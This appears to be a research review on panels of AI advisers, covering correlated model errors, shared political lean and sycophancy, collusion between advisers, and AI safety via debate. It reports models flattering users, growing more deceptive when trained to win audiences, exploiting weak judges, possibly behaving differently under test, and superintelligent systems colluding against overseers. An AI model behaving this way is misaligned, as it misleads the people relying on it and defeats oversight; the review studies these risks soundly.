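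Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for an official who wants two good advisers, because the better they are, the less likely one is to notice the other's mistakes.

When advisers share their mistakes, a panel of ten is worth fewer than ten. Suppose each adviser's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ. The average of N figures then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The official could get the same variance from a smaller panel of independent advisers, whose number is

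N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This effective number is N when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. It never exceeds 1/ρ, however many advisers join the panel.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to simulated markets in which AI agents bet on which of two answers was true. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an error correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy. Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies did no better. Across four families of small models, the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test that targets popular misconceptions, so shared errors may be more common there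 than elsewhere.

Begin and colleagues also traced part of the correlation to one stage of training, direct preference optimisation. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model, published versions from before and after this stage. It raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Developers use the same kind of training to reduce bias, so de-biasing may make an adviser's mistakes more uniform. But this evidence comes from copies of the same model, so it does not show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

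Larger models from different companies can also make closely correlated errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Dropping the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro puts the effective number of forecasters at about 1.3, though the formula gives 1.18.

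These correlations partly reflect how hard the future is to predict. Spiro measures an error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who said 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned from entirely different sources. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier work, not from these 568 questions.

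Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, separated the part of a model's error that every copy repeats from the part that varies between attempts. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. About 91 percent of the variation in a typical model's errors came from the repeated part. Averaging thirty copies therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 percent. Three rounds of discussion made the copies agree much more closely but hardly changed their shared error.

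Panels of AI judges, which developers use to grade other models' answers, have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

The official wants to know how much one more adviser would help, so the last column of the table gives the formula's result for two advisers at each correlation.

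| Advisers | Error correlation | Number on the panel | Worth of the panel | Worth of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Three companies' models (Spiro) | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.13 |
| Copies of one model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| Different open models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 | 1.26 |
| Four model families (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.43 |
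| AI judges (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 | 1.44 |

Voting has the same problem as averaging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

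Some pairs of models differ much more. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. The deviations of eight of the models correlated at 0.85 to 0.95, but those of Claude and Gemini correlated at only 0.12. Spiro had found a correlation of 0.74 for models by the same two companies, so the correlation seems to depend heavily on the task, and perhaps on the version. An official who plans to use two models would do best to measure their correlation on the kind of question she will ask them.

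### How much agreement is too much

Two advisers who are right about easy bridges and wrong about hard ones will often agree, even if nothing connects them. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that many claims of excessive agreement overlook this. They reanalyse the two leaderboards used by Kim and colleagues, whose study Garg also worked on. Using a method from educational testing, they estimate how hard each question is and how able each model is, then check whether any agreement remains unexplained. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

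A second experiment makes that result harder to interpret. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. Adding other companies' models showed that some of those questions were hard only for OpenAI's, and the correlation reappeared. The models on Helm may also be too similar for the analysis to detect what they share, and Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether this is so. The Hugging Face models, which come from more varied sources, formed two clusters. The clusters matched the models' developers more closely than their strengths, so some of the models' agreement probably comes from shared origins.

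Jo and colleagues also prove that an analyst who allows for enough hidden features of the questions can explain away any amount of agreement. Therefore, no statistical test can settle the matter unless the analyst also judges which kinds of agreement to expect.

When the official averages two figures, the second adds equally little whether both are wrong because the bridge is hard to assess or because both models learned from the same bad source. The raw correlations are therefore the right ones to use for averaging. The cause of the shared error matters when she considers paying for an adviser with different training, because different training won't help much with a bridge that everybody finds hard to assess. Fortuna and Bertalanič stress that their correlations do not identify a cause.

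### Whether the models lean the same way

The formula for the effective number assumes that the advisers' errors average out to zero over many questions. If their figures are too high by m on average, the expected squared error of the panel's average is

m² + σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

If an engineer always adds 1 million and an auditor always subtracts 1 million, m is zero. Replacing the auditor with a second engineer who also adds 1 million raises m to 1 million, and hiring more engineers like them doesn't reduce it.

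Several of the studies on errors found such a common direction. Spiro's three models all overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points. All 15 models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment gave estimates that were too high on average, though for five of them the difference could have been chance. Because the errors had the same sign, averaging across models did not reduce the overall bias. These errors are systematic, but nobody has shown that they are deliberate. An official who takes the figures at face value is misled either way. But she can correct for an expert's mistake more easily than for an engineer's deliberate padding, because the mistaken expert will not change his report when she discounts it.

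Political lean is better evidence of a shared preference. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, put eight models through 20 role-playing scenarios about issues such as trade unions and free healthcare. Three AI judges scored the responses from −100 (entirely right-wing) to 100 (entirely left-wing). Seven of the models averaged between 25 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. (Elsewhere the paper gives Grok a score of −22.7.)

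The judges also gave 15.5 to a response that Khetan and Khetan wrote to be balanced, so zero may not be the right midpoint. Measured from 15.5, the seven models still lean left, by 9 to 23 points, and Grok leans right by about 23. An official who wanted politically opposed advisers might therefore find a pair, though Grok's scores varied widely between scenarios. If she picked two of the eight models at random, both would lean left three times out of four.

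*The Hidden Bias* (2025) also found a shared bias. Every model it examined scored as economically left and socially libertarian on a common political questionnaire. The paper suggests that the models learned this from similar text but does not test that explanation. Spiro offers a little evidence for it. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were too optimistic about roughly the same topics as the models were later, with a correlation of 0.87. The models could have learned that pattern from human writing, but the comparison covers only five topics.

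Sycophancy is also widespread. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 publicly available models. The models tended to endorse users' actions even when most people thought the user was in the wrong, and they endorsed 47 percent of actions in a set chosen to be problematic. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that reported levels of sycophancy vary with the model, language and topic.

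Two sycophantic advisers share a bias toward the answer the official wants, so if she hopes for a small bill, both will tend to underestimate it. In principle, she could get oppositely biased advisers from a single model by suggesting to one that she expects a large bill and to the other that she expects a small one. The tests of sycophancy do not show whether two such advisers would check each other's figures.

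### How likely the second adviser has to be opposed

Suppose the official can either halve the engineer's bias of 1 million or hire an AI auditor whose bias is also 1 million in size. The auditor was supposed to lean low, but with probability p training gave it the same bias as the engineer. Suppose also that the official learns which way the auditor leans before she relies on it.

If the auditor leans low, it speaks first and the engineer may overrule it, for a loss of 0.0004. If it leans high, she ignores it and consults the engineer alone, for a loss of 0.0278. Halving the engineer's bias would have given her 0.0139. The two remedies are equally good when

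0.0278p + 0.0004(1 − p) = 0.0139,

which gives a p of about 0.49. An opposed auditor removes almost the whole loss and a like-biased one removes none of it, so a fifty-fifty chance of opposition is worth about as much as removing half. More thorough training sets a higher standard. If training could cut the engineer's bias by 90 percent, the auditor would have to be opposed in more than 91 percent of cases.

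The 0.49 figure depends on an equilibrium that small measurement errors can upset, and on an official who doesn't let the engineer set the budget. The next table shows results under different assumptions.

| How the official uses the experts | Loss if the auditor is opposed | Loss if it shares the bias | Loss after halving the engineer's bias | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor first, engineer may overrule it | 0.0004 | 0.0278 | 0.0139 | 0.49 |
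| Best equilibrium that survives any small error | 0.0107 | 0.0278 | 0.0139 | 0.18 |
| One question each | 0.0161 | 0.0278 | 0.0139 | none |
| Auditor first if opposed, otherwise the engineer decides under a cap | 0.0004 | 0.0062 | 0.0016 | 0.22 |

If she can ask each adviser only one question, halving the bias is better even when the auditor is certain to be opposed.

No study has estimated p for a pair of deployed advisers. The political results suggest that p would often be above 0.49 for two models picked at random, but a developer who deliberately trains one model to lean the other way should do better than a random pairing.

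### When the official cannot tell

An official who does not know which kind of auditor she has can't tell from the reports, because the auditor and the engineer agree in both cases. If the auditor leans low and reports the true cost, the engineer accepts its figure. If it shares the engineer's bias, it adds 1 million to the true cost, and he accepts that too because it is exactly what he wants.

If she keeps to her usual rule, the two advisers will get her to approve whatever the engineer would have chosen, up to 12 million. Her loss is then 0.0066, 17 times what she expects. This is still lower than the 0.0278 she would lose after unmasking the auditor and asking the engineer for advice, but only because she has unintentionally let the engineer decide. At this bias, she does better when he decides than when he advises. If she had known, she could have let him decide under a cap of 11 million,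 for a loss of 0.0062. So when delegation is possible, not knowing lowers the break-even probability slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20.

The damage is much greater if the second adviser has a larger bias. Under the rule that lets the engineer overrule the first speaker, the size of the first speaker's bias does not matter as long as it is opposed to the engineer's, so a developer may accept an auditor with a strong downward bias. Suppose the developer gets the direction wrong, and the auditor wants 5 million too much, like the building contractor. It names 8 million for a repair that costs 3 million. The engineer would prefer 4 million, but the rule only lets him raise the figure, so he says nothing. The official's loss is about 0.11, which is worse than the 0.083 with no advice. Compared with halving the engineer's bias and letting him decide, hiring this auditor is worthwhile only if the chance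 that it is biased in the wrong direction is below about 1 percent.

Doubt also harms the official when the auditor really is opposed. Suppose she thinks that one unchallenged figure in five is 1 million too high, so she approves 5.8 million when she hears 6 million. If the repair does cost 6 million, the engineer wants 7 million and now has a reason to object to an honest report. Objecting gets him 8 million, which is 1 million from what he wants, while 5.8 million is 1.2 million away. The rule that made the auditor honest no longer works as intended, and the official loses some of the benefit of a genuine opponent.

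She can learn more by testing the auditor on bridges whose costs she already knows. This shows which way its advice is biased, provided it does not behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Making advisers differ

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when a developer with one dataset can produce several models that do not all fail on the same case, and finds that the answer depends on why a model fails.

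Models trained on the same data can all miss something the data lack. Suppose hidden corrosion affects one bridge in 1,000, and a developer trains ten models on the same 1,000 inspection records. There is a 37 percent chance that the records include no corroded bridge. If so, none of the ten models can learn to spot the problem, and training ten more on those records won't help. To bring that chance below 1 percent, the developer needs about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning method can avoid such an increase in data.

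A model can also fail because of random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed, the number that fixes those choices, may then give a model that gets the case right. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound for learning methods that usually give the same answer on a case when the seed stays the same and the data change. If one model is wrong about a case with probability q, and a change of data changes the answer with probability r, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

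(2q + √r)ᵏ.

With q = 0.05 and r = 0.01, three models would all be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. This bound holds for at least 90 percent of the data sets the developer might have drawn. But methods with this property need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues expect that training each model on separate data would be more practical.

Changing the training seed made little difference in one experiment with language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two AI judges that differed only in that seed. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same collection. Adding the second judge increased the panel's effective size by only 0.11.

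These remedies address shared mistakes but may do nothing about a shared bias. If every inspection record comes from a firm that pads its estimates, a developer who trains one model on each half of the records will get two models that produce inflated estimates.

Instructions may work better for bias. Begin and colleagues told some agents to bet against the truth, and their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of honest copies of the same model. Giving ten honest copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. A decision maker can therefore get some opposition from a single model, but she may have to ask for a lot of it. If the model already leans 1 million high, an instruction to lean 1 million low only makes it neutral. An instruction to lean 3 million low leaves it 2 million below the true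 cost, and an opposed first speaker can be that biased without adding to her loss.

### When advisers agree on a lie

So far, the advisers have acted separately. If they can make agreements, biases in the same direction become much more dangerous. Suppose the repair costs 5 million, and the engineer and the contractor report at the same time to an official who believes the lower of their two figures. If they agree to say 6 million, the engineer gets the budget he wants and the contractor gets closer to the 10 million he wants. Both gain from agreeing on any exaggeration of less than 2 million.

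The engineer and the auditor cannot find a lie that suits them both, because any budget above 5 million is worse for the auditor than the truth, and any budget below it is worse for the engineer. Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, proved that under fairly general conditions, a decision maker can get colluding experts to disclose everything if and only if the resulting decision is Pareto undominated for them. A decision is Pareto undominated if no alternative would make some of the experts better off and none worse off. Opposed experts meet this condition when there is one budget to set, and like-biased experts do not.

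Opposed experts may still gain by trading favours across decisions. Suppose there are two bridges. The engineer cares three times as much about the first as about the second, and the auditor cares three times as much about the second as about the first. They agree to report half a million too much for the first bridge and half a million too little for the second. The engineer's loss (in millions squared, weighted by how much he cares) falls from 3 to 0.75 on the first bridge and rises from 1 to 2.25 on the second. His total falls from 4 to 3, and so does the auditor's. Both advisers give the official the same wrong budget for each bridge. If both men cared equally about both bridges, the same trade would leave each of them worse off. If they could pay each other, they would not need a second bridge, because the engineer could pay the auditor to accept a higher budget on the first.

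An AI adviser might handle thousands of decisions, which gives it many more opportunities for such trades.

Eric Drexler, a researcher who proposes using many competing AI systems to keep each other in check, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, have argued about whether any such arrangement can be safe. Yudkowsky objects that systems much more intelligent than their overseers will find a way to cooperate whenever they all gain by it. Drexler answered that dismissing the whole approach would take something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect a proof, and he accepted that some possible group of superintelligent systems would contain one that betrays the others, but he doubted that this would help humanity much.

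Zapechelnyuk's theorem suggests that both are partly right. When experts have nothing to gain from a common lie, intelligence alone does not give them a reason to tell one. But more capable advisers will probably be better at finding trades across decisions, and under the theorem, full disclosure fails once the truth leaves such a trade open. Drexler's proposal depends on real differences between the systems. In a comment in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he distinguishes it from schemes that combine many instances of one system, which lack diverse systems, competition and adversarial roles. Copies of one model that play the engineer and the auditor have opposed roles but lack diversity. If they also share an underlying aim unrelated to bridges, they may both gain from the same lie.

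## What happens when people and AI judges hear opposed advisers

Copies of one model may share a bias, but a developer can still assign them opposite sides of a question and reward each copy for arguing its side. Courts use lawyers similarly. The advisers' biases then come from their pay or instructions, so the decision maker knows which side each one favors.

### Paying each side for its own case

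*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic argument for creating bias on purpose. In the bridge example, the engineer already knows the cost, and the official only has to get him to reveal it. But in *Advocates*, somebody still has to look for the facts, and the decision maker cannot see how hard anyone has looked.

Suppose the official will approve 6 million for the bridge unless she learns of a reason to change the amount. Hidden corrosion would justify 8 million, and a cheaper repair method would justify 4 million. Looking for either one takes effort worth 10,000 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out and the budget stays at 6 million. Nobody can forge or hide evidence, but the official can base pay only on the budget she approves.

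The official could ask one neutral investigator to do both searches and pay him a bonus if the budget changes. One search gives him a 30 percent chance of the bonus. Doing both raises that only to 42 percent, because one finding may cancel out the other. To make the extra search worth his effort, the bonus has to be about 83,000, so she pays 35,000 on average.

The official could instead hire two investigators, paying one a bonus if the budget rises and the other a bonus if it falls. Each then has a 21 percent chance of earning his bonus by searching, so a bonus of about 48,000 is enough to get him to search. The official pays 20,000 in total on average, which just covers the effort of two searches. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would persuade a single investigator to do both searches.

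The neutral investigator costs more to hire. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that also reward the information an agent provides, and again finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones. But this argument assumes that the official can verify the evidence. When she can't, a paid advocate has the same reason to exaggerate as the engineer does.

### Rewarding AI models for winning

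Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Developers could then use the verdicts to train the models. The aim is to let people supervise systems that know more than they do.

The engineer wants only 1 million extra, but a debater who has to argue that a repair costs more than 6 million wants to win whatever the true cost is. This makes the debater like an extremist in Krishna and Morgan's model, where two opposed extremists tell the decision maker nothing.

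Debate can work only if the judge can check some of what the debaters claim. If one debater says the steel is sound, the other can quote the line of the survey that records rust. The proposal's premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

### Two opposed advisers compared with one

Most experiments compare debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that the experimenters assign and that is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes this baseline to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. In that study and a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the advisers could read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors under consultancy in the 2023 study arose because the consultant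 obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. With debate, their non-expert human judges were up to 88 percent accurate.

Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges in that situation and found that debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. The early results therefore left it unclear whether an opponent helps a judge reason or mainly brings out hidden evidence.

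Newer experiments test whether debate can correct people who start with strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. Copies of GPT-4o, given reference sources to cite, served as debaters and consultants, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

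Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no private sources, so the debaters' only advantage over the non-expert human judges was greater knowledge and skill. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Both teams also tested AI models as judges. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the judge heard the advice.

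| Judges | Debate, before → after (%) | Consultancy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All human judges (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Those with mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Those with sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Human judges (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 76.6 |

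In the COVID-19 study, debate beat consultancy by about 10 points. Most of that gap came from people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of sessions with a lone consultant and 9 percent of debates. Sceptical judges improved with both, and the 4.7-point difference between their final scores in the two formats could easily be chance.

Carro and colleagues' figures are less impressive than they look. The debate group started below 50 percent on questions with two possible answers, so its members would have improved just by guessing again. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, which could be chance with about 80 to 90 people in each. In another part of the experiment, other participants read debates before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent, with no further gain from the discussion. That supports the finding,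 though the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

### When the judge is an AI

AI judges would be much cheaper than people, but the results for them are mixed. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate helped every AI judge. A small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, reached 71 percent accuracy with debate, 19 points more than with consultancy. GPT-4o reached 78.5 percent when it played a person with specified views that the debaters knew, compared with 69.8 percent without such a role.

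Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate varied among AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 also did slightly worse after a debate, though the decline could be due to chance. When the experimenters instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the general topic, it answered 13 percent of the related questions correctly without a debate and 8 percent after one, apparently because it used the debate to find support for that belief.

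Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the uneven results. A strong model proposed and defended solutions to programming problems and to ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In the debates, another copy of the strong model also assessed the solution as a critic. The judge could see everything except the correct answer.

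Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Under the main instructions, the critic improved this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models and had no clear effect in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without testing either side. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

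An auditor is therefore worth hearing if he can spot errors that the official would miss and she then looks at the evidence he points to. It is less clear whether he has to be biased. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic's job was to assess the proposed solution, and it was free to agree with it. Most of the benefit came from its first assessment, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. So an unbiased critic might have helped just as much as an opposed one.

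### Opposed advisers or one honest adviser

Consultancy is a weak baseline for choosing between a second expert and de-biasing, because its lone adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time and so is not de-biased. Elasky and colleagues avoided part of this problem by letting the lone adviser defend its own solution, and they still found gains from the critic in three pairings.

Rahman and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison with an honest adviser. With the groups combined, people chose the right answer in 84 percent of sessions when a lone consultant argued for the truth and 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. With debate, they did so in 70 percent. A consultant who always argued for the truth would thus have beaten debate by 14 points. By interpolation, adding an opponent improved accuracy about as much as having the consultant argue for the truth 70 percent of the time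 instead of 50.

This estimate assumes that people would respond to each argument as they did in the experiment. If they knew their adviser was usually honest, they would probably follow it more often, and a smaller improvement in honesty might be enough. But an unbiased adviser can still be mistaken, so de-biasing alone would not always put it on the correct side.

*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making but Reduces Trust* (Lai and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment that comes closest to comparing opposed advisers with a neutral one. It tested partisan assistants, a neutral assistant, and pairs of assistants whose biases lay on either side of the participant's own. People made better decisions with biased assistants but trusted them less.

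The bridge models cannot produce that result, because the official in them never becomes careless when her adviser is neutral. If real users do, de-biasing has a hidden drawback. But reduced trust is also a drawback, because a person who distrusts a useful adviser may stop consulting it.

### What people learn about a lone adviser

The bridge models also assume that the official knows how biased the engineer is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether people can work out an adviser's bias from experience. Students answered two-choice questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer.

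In one experiment, the assistant was right in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence. The table shows how often this changed the student's mind.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students told the correct answer each time | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
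| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

On a question with two possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided the listener knows it and picks the other answer. Students who received feedback partly learned to do this. Those without feedback did not learn to distrust the assistant that had always been wrong. (The difference between 38 and 48 percent could be chance.)

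Feedback could also make students easier to mislead. After four correct answers, the assistant was much better at talking students into a false one if they had been able to confirm that the earlier answers were right. An adviser with a hidden bias could exploit this by being accurate about small matters and misleading people about a large one. An opposing adviser could warn people when this happens, but Jones and colleagues did not test two assistants together.

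The students trusted the AI more than they would have trusted a person. In another experiment with feedback, AI advisers persuaded them 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisers. A decision maker may therefore follow a single AI adviser too readily, which makes undetected bias more harmful and a second opinion more useful.

### Whether the truth is easier to defend

Debate depends on the correct side having some advantage with the judge, and one-on-one conversations suggest that it often does. When a consultant in Rahman and colleagues' study disagreed with a person's first answer, it changed the person's mind 75 percent of the time if the consultant was right and 51 percent if it was wrong. Jones and colleagues found a similar gap in students' first conversations, with 84 percent persuaded by a true claim and 57 percent by a false one.

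But the gap disappeared on the questions the students had been least sure about. In the experiment without feedback, the assistant won about nine out of ten of those conversations and was no more persuasive when it was right. A plausible reason is that people can recognise a false argument only if they already know something about the subject, which is a problem for a method meant to help people supervise experts.

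An opposing adviser might supply the missing knowledge. In Carro and colleagues' study, people with little confidence in their first answers gained slightly more from debate than confident people did, though the difference could be chance. After a debate, 61 percent of people's judgments were correct overall, but the figure was 74 percent when they reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A decision maker could therefore accept the confident verdicts and look further into the rest.

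However, rhetoric can still sway judges when each adviser has an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative presentation moved human judges of AI debates towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

Using several judges helps in some cases. When Carro and colleagues combined people's individual verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46 percent before the debates to 65 percent afterwards. With AI judges, the result depended on whether the panel mixed models. The experimenters gave some judges on each panel a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then let them discuss the debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 17 percent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 9 percent of the time.

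In panels of seven that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personal backgrounds, the figures were 11 and 28 percent, so discussion moved the panels toward the truth overall. Diversity among the judges may matter as well as opposition between the advisers. But the mixed panels were already more accurate before the debate, so they may simply have contained better judges.

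### What happens when models train to win

In most of these experiments, the debaters argue an assigned side and get no further training on the verdicts. A deployed adviser might be different, because companies gain when people prefer their model's answers. El and Zou (2025) studied how this kind of competition affects a model's honesty in *Moloch's Bargain*.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, election statements or social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the message it preferred from each pair and explained why. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, on the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked new messages for false or harmful content. The next table gives results for the version with comments. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that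 the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and fault | Model | Trained model's win rate | Messages with the fault, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
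| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric in the election statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also increased for both models. Nine of the ten combinations of model and fault got worse, although both models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons.

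Some of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained without the audience's comments and the rise from Llama trained with them. This pairing makes the trade-off look neater than it was, though misrepresentation rose under both methods.

These models competed without opposing each other. Both pitches in a pair advertised the same product, and neither model could point out a false claim in the other's. They were more like the engineer and the building contractor, who both want to spend more, than like the engineer and the auditor. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for pleasing an audience can make it less honest, but it did not test whether an opponent with a reason to expose false claims would prevent this.

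Carro and colleagues summarise several early results from research on training with debate. Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, whereas stronger consultants lowered it. In a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found in another 2026 study that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.
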